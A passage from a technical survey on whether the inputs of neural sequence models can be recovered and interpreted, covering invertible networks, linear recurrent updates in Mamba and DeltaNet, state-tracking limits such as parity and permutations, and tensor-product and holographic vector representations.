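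### Image classifiers that keep everything

A recurrent network must forget because its state has a fixed size and new inputs keep arriving. A network that classifies single images doesn't have this problem, so it can show what happens when a network trained on a task keeps its entire input.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same trick of splitting the data into two parts:

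$$x_{j+1} = S\tilde{x}_j, \qquad \tilde{x}_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde{x}_j)$$

Here $S$ only rearranges numbers, and $F$ is a stack of ordinary non-linear layers. The inverse undoes the rearrangement to get $\tilde{x}_j$, computes $F(\tilde{x}_j)$ again and subtracts it. The network loses information only at the end, when it averages over the image and computes a score for each class.

One version misclassified 24.7% of the test images, the same as a standard network (ResNet-50), but needed 181 million parameters instead of 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters, in which every layer had exactly as many numbers as the image, misclassified 26.7%. Running this smaller version backwards reproduced photographs with a relative error of about three in a million. The smaller version is non-linear and was trained only to classify, yet anyone with its weights can decode it, so Ferrone and Zanzotto's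 two reasons don't rule out decoding, even together.

The exact inverse matters here because the image would be hard to recover from the final representation without it. Near a typical photograph, 1,000 directions out of about 150,000 accounted for 80% of the network's response to small changes. Most other changes to the image barely affected the final representation, though they could still be recovered from it. The classes also became easier to separate from layer to layer. Many researchers had attributed this to networks discarding irrelevant detail, but this network kept all of it.

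However, being able to recover the whole image did not explain the classifications. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) simplified the end of the network so that 1,000 entries of its final vector were the class scores and the classifier ignored the rest. This network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet images, about as many as some standard networks. They then combined the scores from one image with the ignored entries from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first, so most of what a person would see in a picture was in the entries the classifier ignored.

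Such pictures are artificial, and the scores might still track the right features in natural photographs. Jacobsen and his co-authors found stronger evidence in a second experiment, on handwritten digits. They added a single pixel to each training image, in a position that indicated the digit. The invertible network made no mistakes while the pixel was present, and got 57% wrong when they removed it. The errors showed that its answers had depended largely on the pixel. Decoding the network's final vector could not have shown this, because the whole digit was recoverable from it with or without the pixel.

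They blamed the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. They therefore trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored entries, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the label into the scores. The error without the pixel fell to 35%, so the network was using more of the digit, though still not all that it needed.

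### Reversible sequence models in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models mostly use reversibility between layers instead of between tokens. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, replaced the usual step from one transformer layer to the next with

$$p^{(\ell+1)} = p^{(\ell-1)} + 2h f(p^{(\ell)})$$

where $p^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors of all tokens at layer $\ell$, $f$ is a full transformer layer and $h$ is a fixed step size. Subtracting the last term gives back $p^{(\ell-1)}$. Recomputing the layers typically adds 30–50% to the computation, and the models performed as well as ordinary ones or better.

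These models do well without forgetting between layers because $p^{(\ell)}$ has a separate vector for every token, so new tokens don't have to displace old ones. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, used the same construction to train a model with about 120 billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Shravan claims only that this saved memory, not that it improved accuracy, since a non-reversible version of that size would not have fitted on the machine.

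Something similar is possible over time if the state can grow. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) proves that one can recover every input exactly from the final state of a non-linear recurrent network that keeps a separate slice of its state for each input. At each step, the network moves the slices along and applies the squashing function to them again, so recovering an input requires undoing the function as many times as the network applied it to that slice. Unlike MacKay's inverse, this one doesn't need the text, but the state must be as long as all the inputs together.

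Forgetting still makes it hard to recover earlier states when the state has a fixed size. Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing*, designed a recurrent network whose units communicate through a simulated medium that carries waves. A number $\alpha$ for each block of the medium sets how quickly its waves fade, and at $\alpha = 1$ they don't fade at all. Given the inputs, one can recover earlier states by running the medium backwards. With $\alpha = 1$ in every block, the error in gradients computed from the recovered states stayed below 0.00001 over 784 steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in some blocks, the error grew by a factor of 1.42 per step and passed 0.001 after 44 steps, which double precision only delayed to 101 steps.

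Training nevertheless led to some forgetting. In a test of recalling five tokens after a long run of blanks, the network performed at chance until training had brought one block close to $\alpha = 1$, while other blocks continued to fade. In a network trained to classify images read one pixel at a time, one block had $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and the others settled between 0.31 and 0.46. Reversing such a network reliably requires storing some of its states along the way. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes a similar remedy between layers, where the inverse divides by one minus a gate and uses saved values at certain recorded positions.

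Widely used recurrent designs keep their forget gates. *V-CoLA* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet, which is part of the language model Qwen3.5, scales its memory by a number between 0 and 1 at each token. Another recurrent model, Mamba-2, has trouble with texts longer than those it was trained on. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) links this trouble to a failure to forget, which it attributes to states that are too large for the training texts.

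## Recurrent networks with linear state updates

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 both forget old information, and in both the new state is a linear function of the old one. If Ferrone and Zanzotto were right that non-linearity hinders interpretation, removing the squashing function from the update should make a recurrent network easier to interpret. One team built a network for this purpose.

### A separate matrix for every character

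Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of a text with the update

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

Each character $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and bias vector $b_x$. The network turns the state into a score for each possible next character, $l_t = W_{ro} h_t + b_{ro}$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

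The update is linear in the state but not in the inputs, because each character selects a matrix and these matrices are multiplied together. Using a separate matrix for each character, instead of a single matrix for all of them, improved performance from 3.1 to 1.58 bits per character (the average number of bits it takes to encode the next character using the network's predictions).

Without a squashing function, one can multiply out the updates. After three characters, the state is

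$$h_3 = W_{x_3}W_{x_2}W_{x_1}h_0 + W_{x_3}W_{x_2}b_{x_1} + W_{x_3}b_{x_2} + b_{x_3}$$

There is one term for the starting state and one for each character. The scores split in the same way:

$$l_t = b_{ro} + \sum_{s=0}^{t} \kappa_s^t, \qquad \kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}$$

where $b_{x_0}$ stands for $h_0$. The difference between two letters' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so each term multiplies the odds by a known factor.

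For example, after "annual reve" the main candidates for the next character are "n", for "revenue", and "r", for "reverse". The terms for " reve" alone favour "r", but adding the terms for " annual" shifts the prediction to "n". One can also add up the terms for whole words. When the network predicted the word "than", the largest contributions came from "was" and "higher".

The term for a character depends on the characters after it but not on those before it, so " reve" has the same effect after any text. In a tanh network, its effect would depend on the network's state when it reached those letters.

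### Taking a bracket counter apart

The linear update also allows a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a network with state $Qh$ and matrices $QW_xQ^{-1}$ behaves identically once its biases and readout are adjusted to match. A tanh update does not allow this, because tanh acts on each entry separately. Foerster and colleagues used a change of coordinates to explain a small network completely.

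A 35-unit network was trained to count how deeply nested a text was in round and square brackets, up to a depth of five. It had to report both counts one step late, so it needed a memory. In the original coordinates, its matrices and states showed no obvious pattern. After a change of coordinates, each current count appeared as a single 1 in a row of positions. An opening square bracket moved the 1 for square brackets one place along and left the 1 for round brackets where it was. A closing bracket moved the 1 for its type back. A second block of the state copied the previous counts for the output. The network made noticeable use of only 24 of its 35 dimensions.

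This explanation is faithful because it describes the matrices that perform the computation. But it doesn't let a reader recover the text, since many strings of brackets lead to the same two counts.

### The cost in accuracy

The table compares the network with LSTMs on Text8, which is Wikipedia text that uses only 27 distinct characters, and on the larger Billion Word Benchmark. Lower values are better. Most of the LSTM results on Text8 come from Collins and colleagues.

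| Test | Parameters | Switched linear network | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text8, bits per character | 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Text8, bits per character | 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Text8, bits per character | 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Text8 in pairs, bits per pair | 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Billion Word, bits per character | 41 million (LSTM: 44 million) | 1.36 | 1.10 |

On Text8, the network with linear state updates performed as well as the non-linear networks at the largest size and slightly worse at the smaller ones. The gap was much wider on the Billion Word Benchmark, which has a larger character set and far more varied text.

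A likely reason is that each symbol needs its own matrix, so the parameters have to be divided among the symbols. With 1.28 million parameters, a network with 27 matrices can have 216 hidden units. When Foerster and colleagues fed in characters two at a time, the network needed 729 matrices, so the same number of parameters allows only about 40 units. With 216 units, a vocabulary of 10,000 words would require 467 million parameters.

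### Parity, and an exact split that explains nothing

A character's bias adds a term to the scores, and its matrix changes every earlier term. The split attributes only the added term to the character.

A network that tracks parity, meaning whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, shows how much this can leave out. It has one hidden unit, no biases and a starting state of $h_0 = 1$, with $W_0 = 1$ and $W_1 = -1$. Each 1 flips the sign of the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state is 1 after an even number of ones and −1 after an odd number. This fully explains the network's behavior, and anyone can test the explanation by flipping the sign of the state halfway through a sequence and checking that the final answer flips too.

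The exact split assigns the whole output to the starting state. Every input gets a term of zero because all the biases are zero, although changing any one input would reverse the answer.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a slightly different recurrence for parity. It starts at 0, keeps the state after a 0, and replaces $h$ with $1 - h$ after a 1. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the two networks split their final states as follows:

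| Network | Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No biases | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| With a bias for 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Both final states mean "odd". The second state is always $(1 - h)/2$, where $h$ is the first, so the two networks perform the same computation and differ only in the zero point and scale of their states. Yet one split gives the 1s no credit, while the other gives them credit with alternating signs.

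The same problem affects larger networks of this type. Adding a fixed vector $c$ to every state, including the starting one, leaves all predictions unchanged if the biases become

$$b_x' = b_x + c - W_x c, \qquad b_{ro}' = b_{ro} - W_{ro}c$$

but it changes the terms in the split. Foerster and colleagues described an earlier split of LSTM outputs as exact but not unique, and in this sense theirs is not unique either. The credit for " annual" depends partly on where training happened to put the zero point. Running the network on the text with and without " annual" would avoid this problem, because the predictions themselves don't depend on $c$.

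Parity also shows that a linear state update does not guarantee that the inputs can be recovered from the state. The update has no squashing function, but the state is always either 1 or −1, which is not enough to identify the inputs.

### Why language models use linear updates

Researchers who build language models chose linear updates mostly for speed. One step turns $h$ into $A_1h + b_1$, and the next turns the result into $A_2(A_1h + b_1) + b_2$. The two steps together are a single step of the same form, with matrix $A_2A_1$ and bias $A_2b_1 + b_2$. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. With enough processors, a text of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024 consecutive steps. A tanh between the steps prevents this shortcut.

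State-space models apply the idea with

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

An early version, S4, uses the same matrix $A$ at every step. Mamba computes a new $A_t$ from each token but keeps it diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by its own number between 0 and 1. Combining two steps requires multiplying their matrices, which for a state of size 1,000 takes about 1,000 multiplications if the matrices are diagonal and about a billion by the standard method if they are dense. These models also place non-linear functions between their layers, which keeps the recurrence within each layer linear.

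Linear attention gives the network a larger state, a matrix $H$. In its simplest form, each token adds the product of a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$, and the network reads the matrix with a query vector $q_t$:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T, \qquad y_t = H_t^T q_t$$

A query similar to an earlier key returns approximately the value stored with it. DeltaNet improves on this by first removing some of what the matrix already holds under the same key:

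$$H_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T) H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^T$$

The key has length 1 and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one.

### Keeping track of swaps

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved a limit on how well S4 and Mamba can track state. Suppose a text describes five balls in a row and then gives instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5". A reader who keeps track of the current arrangement can say where each ball ends up after any number of swaps. S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for texts of arbitrary length. The same limit applies to following chess moves written as pairs of squares and evaluating some computer programs.

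The proof compares networks with circuits. A product of diagonal matrices is a list of products of numbers, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute for inputs of any length. TC⁰ is the class of problems such circuits can solve. Tracking five balls is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, so these circuits cannot solve it unless the two classes are equal. Most researchers expect that they are not equal, but this is unproven. The theorem also assumes that the number of bits per unit grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

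The problem is roughly that diagonal matrices give the same product in either order, whereas swapping balls 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 has a different result from doing the swaps the other way round. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves, without relying on the conjecture, that one diagonal layer at finite precision cannot track any set of reversible moves whose order matters. By the paper's theorem, tracking all rearrangements of three objects takes two layers and tracking those of four takes three, but no fixed number of layers is enough for five. In the paper's experiments, networks with several layers often failed to learn what they could in principle represent.

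Merrill and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and training. They used three sets of 60 moves, one of which was addition modulo 60. A single-layer non-linear recurrent network learned all three at every length they tested. On the two sets where order matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, even though one of those sets lies within TC⁰.

### Parity needs a negative number

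Parity is in TC⁰, so the circuit argument doesn't rule it out, but Mamba fails at it too. Grazzi and colleagues traced this failure to the sign of the transitions, extending an earlier proof for diagonal matrices.

When a linear recurrent unit reads only ones, its update has the form $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. If it is stored in multiples of 1/128, it stops changing within nine updates, and after that no readout can distinguish an odd number of ones from an even number. If $a = 1$, the state counts the ones and eventually exceeds any fixed range. Until then, the readout must compute whether a large number is odd, which is hard to learn. If $a = -1$, the state can alternate forever between two values.

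For larger matrices, the relevant numbers are the eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a finite-precision linear recurrent network cannot solve parity at every length if its transition matrices have only real, non-negative eigenvalues. The result applies to DeltaNet as well as Mamba, because DeltaNet's transition matrix $I - \beta k k^T$ has eigenvalues 1 and $1 - \beta$.

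A one-line code change lets the eigenvalues range from −1 to 1. In Mamba, each transition factor $s$ is replaced with $2s - 1$, and in DeltaNet, $\beta$ is doubled. To test the change on parity, the networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested on sequences of 40 to 256 bits, with 0 representing chance accuracy and 1 representing perfect accuracy. Over three runs, Mamba's best score rose from 0 to 1, and DeltaNet's rose from 0.02 to 1. The change had little effect on ordinary language modelling, but DeltaNet got better at predicting code and mathematics.

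Counting modulo 3 requires cycling through three states. A matrix with only real eigenvalues, applied repeatedly, ends up alternating between at most two, even if some of the eigenvalues are negative. Rotating a vector by 120 degrees gives three states. Real diagonal matrices can't produce this rotation, but DeltaNet's transition matrices can be combined to do so. At $\beta = 2$ the matrix $I - 2kk^T$ is a reflection, and two reflections in mirrors 60 degrees apart make a rotation of 120 degrees.

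Reflections can also swap objects. With $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$,

$$I - 2kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges the first two entries of the state. Any rearrangement of $m$ objects takes at most $m - 1$ swaps, so a layer that can apply $m - 1$ reflections per token can track it. Grazzi and colleagues proved that stacks of such layers can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a finite number of states can check. In the worst case, the number of layers grows exponentially with the number of states.

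### Looking inside a network that uses reflections

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) let DeltaNet apply several reflections per token, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of reflections. They trained single-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. The networks needed two reflections per token for rearrangements of three objects and four for rearrangements of five, as the theory predicts. For four objects the theory predicts three reflections, but two were enough.

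They suspected that the network had found a geometric shortcut. The 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond exactly to the 24 rotations that return a cube to its place, since each rotation rearranges the cube's four long diagonals in a different way. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, so two reflections per token would be enough if the network represented the task this way.

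Two predictions of this hypothesis held inside the network. In one part of the layer, both values of $\beta$ were close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements, so both matrices were reflections. The keys also lay almost entirely in a three-dimensional space, with three directions accounting for over 95% of their variance.

A tanh between updates would have made this analysis much harder, because the transitions would no longer multiply into a single rotation. The evidence is still observational. A stronger test would rotate the state directly and check whether the network outputs the arrangement that the cube predicts.

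Extra reflections may also help a network erase old information. DeltaNet needs 128 tokens to clear a state with 128 rows, because it makes one update per token and each update can erase only one direction, while a network with three updates per token needs only 43. Siems and colleagues suggest that this is why their networks performed better on texts longer than the ones used in training.

### One matrix per symbol can simulate any finite machine

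Merrill and colleagues also proved that a linear update can do everything a finite-state machine can, provided that each symbol has its own unrestricted matrix. The construction is simple. Take a machine that checks whether a text of a's and b's contains "ab". It needs three states: nothing yet, just seen an "a", and found. Represent them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let

$$W_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

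Each column shows where the symbol sends one of the old states. On "bab", the state starts at (1, 0, 0), stays there after "b", moves to (0, 1, 0) after "a" and ends at (0, 0, 1). Any finite-state machine can be written this way, with one dimension per state.

This is an input-switched affine network without biases, so the parity problem applies here too. In every such network, the exact split attributes the entire result to the starting state.

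The construction also covers non-linear recurrent networks. On a real computer, a non-linear network has a limited number of possible states, so over a fixed vocabulary it is a finite-state machine, and a linear network can copy it exactly. The linear network may need a much larger state, because the construction uses one dimension for each state of the original network. For a GRU with 64 units at 16 bits, that means up to $2^{1024}$ dimensions.

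The other obstacle is speed, because dense matrices make each step slow and combining them in parallel takes far more computation still. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes arbitrary transition matrices as prohibitive in both computation and memory. The matrices above need less of both because each column has only one non-zero entry. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so a computer can store each one as a short list and multiply two in about as many operations as the state has entries. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) builds a model on this pattern. The drawback is that training must select a single position in each column, and this discrete selection has no useful gradient, so it has to be approximated.

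### Recovering the inputs from a linear state

The parity network discards its inputs, but other linear networks keep them in a form that is easy to read. Suppose two units start at 0, and at each step they multiply their old values by 1 and 0.5 respectively, then add the new input. After inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, the state is $(s_1, s_2) = (u_1 + u_2,\; 0.5u_1 + u_2)$. The inputs can then be recovered as $u_1 = 2(s_1 - s_2)$ and $u_2 = 2s_2 - s_1$.

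Orvieto, De and colleagues generalised this in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023). If $N$ units have different factors, a fixed matrix can recover up to $N$ input numbers exactly from the final state, provided the number of inputs is known. No training is necessary, and the factors can be random. The inputs are linearly decodable in the strict sense, and they can be real numbers of any size.

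Rounding errors can still spoil the recovery. If the second factor were 0.99 instead of 0.5, recovering $u_1$ would mean multiplying the difference between the entries, and any error in it, by 100. With real factors, this magnification grows exponentially with the number of units. Complex factors avoid the problem. A complex factor of magnitude 1 rotates the old value without shrinking it, and if the factors are evenly spaced around the unit circle, the state is the Fourier transform of the inputs, which can be inverted without magnifying errors.

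Orvieto and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which the network read one pixel at a time. With random complex factors that could be as small as 0, they could recover only the last part of the image. When all the factors had a magnitude of at least 0.99, they recovered the whole digit. Training the network and the decoder together worked even better. An image has 784 pixels, but 256 units were enough for nearly perfect reconstruction, because the pixels of a digit are far from independent. With smaller states, a non-linear decoder did better than a linear one.

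Orvieto and colleagues later proved that a linear recurrence followed by an ordinary non-linear network can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of a sequence. The linear part stores the inputs, and the non-linear part computes the function. This is consistent with the impossibility results because the proof allows the state to grow with the length of the sequence. A network with room for 100 bits can store them all and then compute their parity, but it can't do this for a sequence of 1,000 bits, whereas the one-unit parity network works at any length.

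Non-linear networks have a similar limit. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that small changes to the inputs can move a state of $d$ entries in at most $d$ independent directions, whatever squashing function the network uses. In its experiments with 200-unit networks, the effective number of directions levelled off well below 200, even when the recurrent matrix was orthogonal and early inputs still had a strong influence on the state. Different inputs moved the state in similar directions, which makes those inputs hard to tell apart.

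### What one can and cannot read off Mamba

Mamba's transitions depend on the tokens, so Orvieto's decoding matrix doesn't apply directly: one would need to know the tokens already to compute the matrix that recovers them. Mamba's transition factors are also real numbers, and those close to 0 erase old values, as a GRU's gates do.

Foerster's split does carry over, but only within a layer. If the layer reads its state with a matrix $C_t$, its output from the recurrence is

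$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} C_t\, (A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j x_j$$

so each earlier position contributes an exact amount. The matrices are diagonal, which makes the product in brackets easy to interpret as well. For each entry of the state, it gives the fraction of an old value that survives. A factor of 0.9 at every step, for example, leaves 12% after 20 tokens. One can therefore see how long each entry keeps what a given position wrote to it.

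The split doesn't capture the effect of a token that matters because of what it erases, just as the ones in the parity example matter because they flip the state. If a full stop sets the factors close to 0, the split includes only what it writes, not its clearing of the memory. In higher layers, the $x_j$ are also outputs of non-linear functions in the layers below, and each may already mix many words, so combining the exact splits from each layer doesn't give an exact split over the text.

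The impossibility proofs can supply some of what the split leaves out by ruling out certain explanations in advance. If a standard Mamba model gets parity right on short sequences, it cannot be flipping a stored bit, because its factors are never negative, so it must be using a method that fails at some length. Merrill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harder tasks, which S4 and Mamba can solve only if a shallow shortcut exists.

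### The case for bringing non-linearity back

Some researchers now argue that the field gave up non-linear updates only because they were slow to train. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) runs these updates in parallel. The method starts with a guess for the hidden states at all positions and replaces the non-linear update near each guess with its best linear approximation. Solving the resulting linear recurrence in parallel gives a better guess. Three rounds of this were enough for the networks used in the paper, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as running the same update step by step.

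To limit the computation needed for the linear approximations, they made the recurrent matrices of their GRUs and LSTMs diagonal. No unit's update can then depend on another unit's previous value, so a layer becomes a collection of one-unit networks whose outputs combine only in the next layer.

Danieli and colleagues' single-layer GRU and LSTM solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 got 51% right, about the same as guessing. They attribute the difference to non-linearity, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because Mamba-2 is also limited to multiplying its state by non-negative factors. Grazzi and colleagues fixed the same failure in Mamba by allowing negative factors while keeping the update linear. On ordinary text, the non-linear networks did slightly worse than Mamba-2. At 7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 8.62, compared with 9.16 for the LSTM, 9.19 for the GRU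 and 9.55 for a transformer.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, blame the weakness of older non-linear networks on the size of their states. A GRU's state is a vector, whereas Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet store a much larger matrix for the same number of parameters. Mishra and colleagues therefore gave a non-linear network a matrix state too:

$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^T), \qquad H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) Z_t$$

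Here $f_t$ is a forget gate that depends only on the current input. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text after training on 100 billion tokens. The larger models use 1.1 billion of their 7 billion parameters for each token.

| Network | Update | State | 410 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain recurrent network | Non-linear | Vector | 33.74 | 17.65 |
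| GRU | Non-linear | Vector | 25.80 | 14.80 |
| M²RNN | Non-linear | Matrix | 22.92 | 13.80 |
| Mamba-2 | Linear | Matrix | 22.93 | 13.73 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | Matrix | 22.70 | 13.89 |

The non-linear network with a matrix state roughly matched the linear ones, although its state was a third the size of Gated DeltaNet's. This non-linear network differs from the GRU in more than state size, but Mishra and colleagues also found that larger states helped when the number of parameters stayed the same. Non-linearity doesn't seem to be why the older networks performed worse.

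They also tested the networks on rearrangements of three objects, training on sequences of length 128 and testing on lengths up to 512. The non-linear networks, M²RNN and the GRU, stayed at 99.5% or better. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task even with negative eigenvalues. A gated version of DeltaProduct with two reflections was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then got worse, even though it can represent the task exactly.

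M²RNN layers still have to process text one step at a time, so Mishra and colleagues replaced only one Gated DeltaNet layer with M²RNN in a 7-billion-parameter model that combines Gated DeltaNet and attention layers. Perplexity fell from 13.51 to 13.07, and training speed stayed within 6% of the original. Only the replaced layer loses the exact split into contributions from its own inputs, and the non-linear functions between layers already prevented that split from being traced back to the words.

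## Tensor products and holographic vectors: built by hand and found in trained networks

Linear attention stores a value by multiplying it with a key, and reads it back with a query. Paul Smolensky proposed essentially the same operation in 1987 as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures. Tony Plate later compressed Smolensky's tensors into vectors of fixed length. Both designed their vectors so that people could take them apart. Researchers have since found similar structure in recurrent networks and language models that nobody designed to have it.

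### Binding words to positions

A tensor product representation describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each in a role, such as a position or a grammatical function. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind filler $f$ to role $r$, one multiplies each entry of $f$ by each entry of $r$. This gives a matrix, $f \otimes r = f r^T$, and the matrices for all the pairs add up to the representation of the whole:

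$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Take the phrase "house boat", with word vectors (1, 2) for "house" and (3, 1) for "boat". Let the role vectors be (0.6, 0.8) for the first position and (0.8, −0.6) for the second. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $T$ by a role vector unbinds the word in that role:

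$$T \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both words can be recovered exactly because the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. "Boat house" gets a different matrix, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), whereas adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both phrases.

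Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that exact unbinding is possible even when the roles aren't perpendicular, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. To recover the word in role $j$, one multiplies by an unbinding vector $u_j$, chosen so that $r_j \cdot u_j = 1$ and $r_i \cdot u_j = 0$ for every other role. If there are more roles than entries in a role vector, this is impossible, and each recovered word contains traces of the others.

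Ferrone and Zanzotto's additive model needed square matrices with $A^TA = I$ and $A^TB = 0$, but no square matrices can satisfy both conditions exactly. The tensor product avoids this problem by using more dimensions. When $f \otimes r$ is written as one long vector, it equals $f$ multiplied by a tall matrix that depends only on the role $r$. If the roles are perpendicular unit vectors, their matrices satisfy both conditions exactly.

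Tensor size becomes a problem in trees, because placing a phrase inside a larger phrase means binding its whole tensor to another role, which multiplies the size by the length of a role vector. With word vectors of 100 entries and two-entry roles for "left" and "right", a word at depth $D$ takes up $100 \times 2^D$ numbers. In a ten-word sentence that branches only to the right, the last words are nine levels down, so they need a tensor of 51,200 numbers, while the ten word vectors together have only 1,000.

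### Compressing the tensor into a vector

Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, keep the length fixed. They bind two vectors of length $d$ by circular convolution:

$$z_j = (a \circledast b)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} a_k\, b_{j-k}$$

The subscripts wrap around, so a subscript of −1 means $d-1$. The tensor product of $a$ and $b$ contains $d^2$ products, and convolution adds them in $d$ groups. For example, convolving (1, 2, 0) with (0, 1, 3) gives (6, 1, 5).

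To get $a$ back, one correlates the result with $b$:

$$(b \star z)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} b_k\, z_{j+k}$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives $b \star (a \circledast b) = a \circledast (b \star b)$. If $b$ is a high-dimensional random vector with norm 1, $b \star b$ is 1 at a shift of zero and close to 0 at every other shift, so convolving $a$ with $b \star b$ returns $a$ plus noise.

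Each of the $d-1$ unwanted terms is small, but together they are about as long as $a$ itself. If the vector is a sum of several bound pairs, each additional pair adds about as much noise again. With $k$ pairs, the cosine between the recovered vector and the right one is about $1/\sqrt{k+1}$, or 0.71 for one pair and 0.5 for three. For a single pair, dividing by the Fourier coefficients of $b$ recovers $a$ exactly, but it magnifies any other noise wherever a coefficient is small.

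A clean-up step compares the noisy recovered vector with a list of known vectors and returns the closest match. Suppose the list has 1,000 wrong words and one right one, and the sum contains three pairs. If the vectors have 512 entries, the right word's dot product with the recovered vector is about 1, and the best wrong word's is about 0.3. With 50 entries, the best wrong word scores about 0.9, so the lookup often fails. *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics* (Lewis, 2024) uses this kind of lookup in a simulated network of spiking neurons to find the known noun closest to the noisy vector for a phrase such as "pet fish".

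### Does convolution lose word order?

Ferrone and Zanzotto accept that holographic vectors are decodable but object that they suit only simple, flat structures. Convolution gives the same result in either order, so if **J**, **e** and **a** stand for John, eat and apple, then $\mathbf{J} \circledast \mathbf{e} \circledast \mathbf{a}$ represents both "John eats the apple" and "the apple eats John".

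Role vectors solve this problem because the sum $\mathbf{J} \circledast \mathbf{subject} + \mathbf{a} \circledast \mathbf{object}$ changes when John and the apple swap roles. The order within each pair doesn't matter, because a reader knows which vectors stand for roles.

Binding a word to its roles is not enough to represent nested clauses. In "Bill said that John left", John is the subject of a clause that is itself an object. In "That Mary saw John surprised Bill", John is the object of a clause that is itself a subject. Binding John to both roles gives $\mathbf{J} \circledast \mathbf{subject} \circledast \mathbf{object}$ in the first sentence and $\mathbf{J} \circledast \mathbf{object} \circledast \mathbf{subject}$ in the second, and the two are equal.

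A fixed permutation can break the tie by scrambling the entries of one vector before each convolution. If the permutation swaps the first two entries of the left-hand vector, the example above gives (3, 2, 7) in one order and (7, 2, 3) in the other. A reader who knows the permutation can undo it after each correlation. (A permutation that merely rotates the entries would not help, because rotating $a$ has the same effect on $a \circledast b$ as rotating $b$.)

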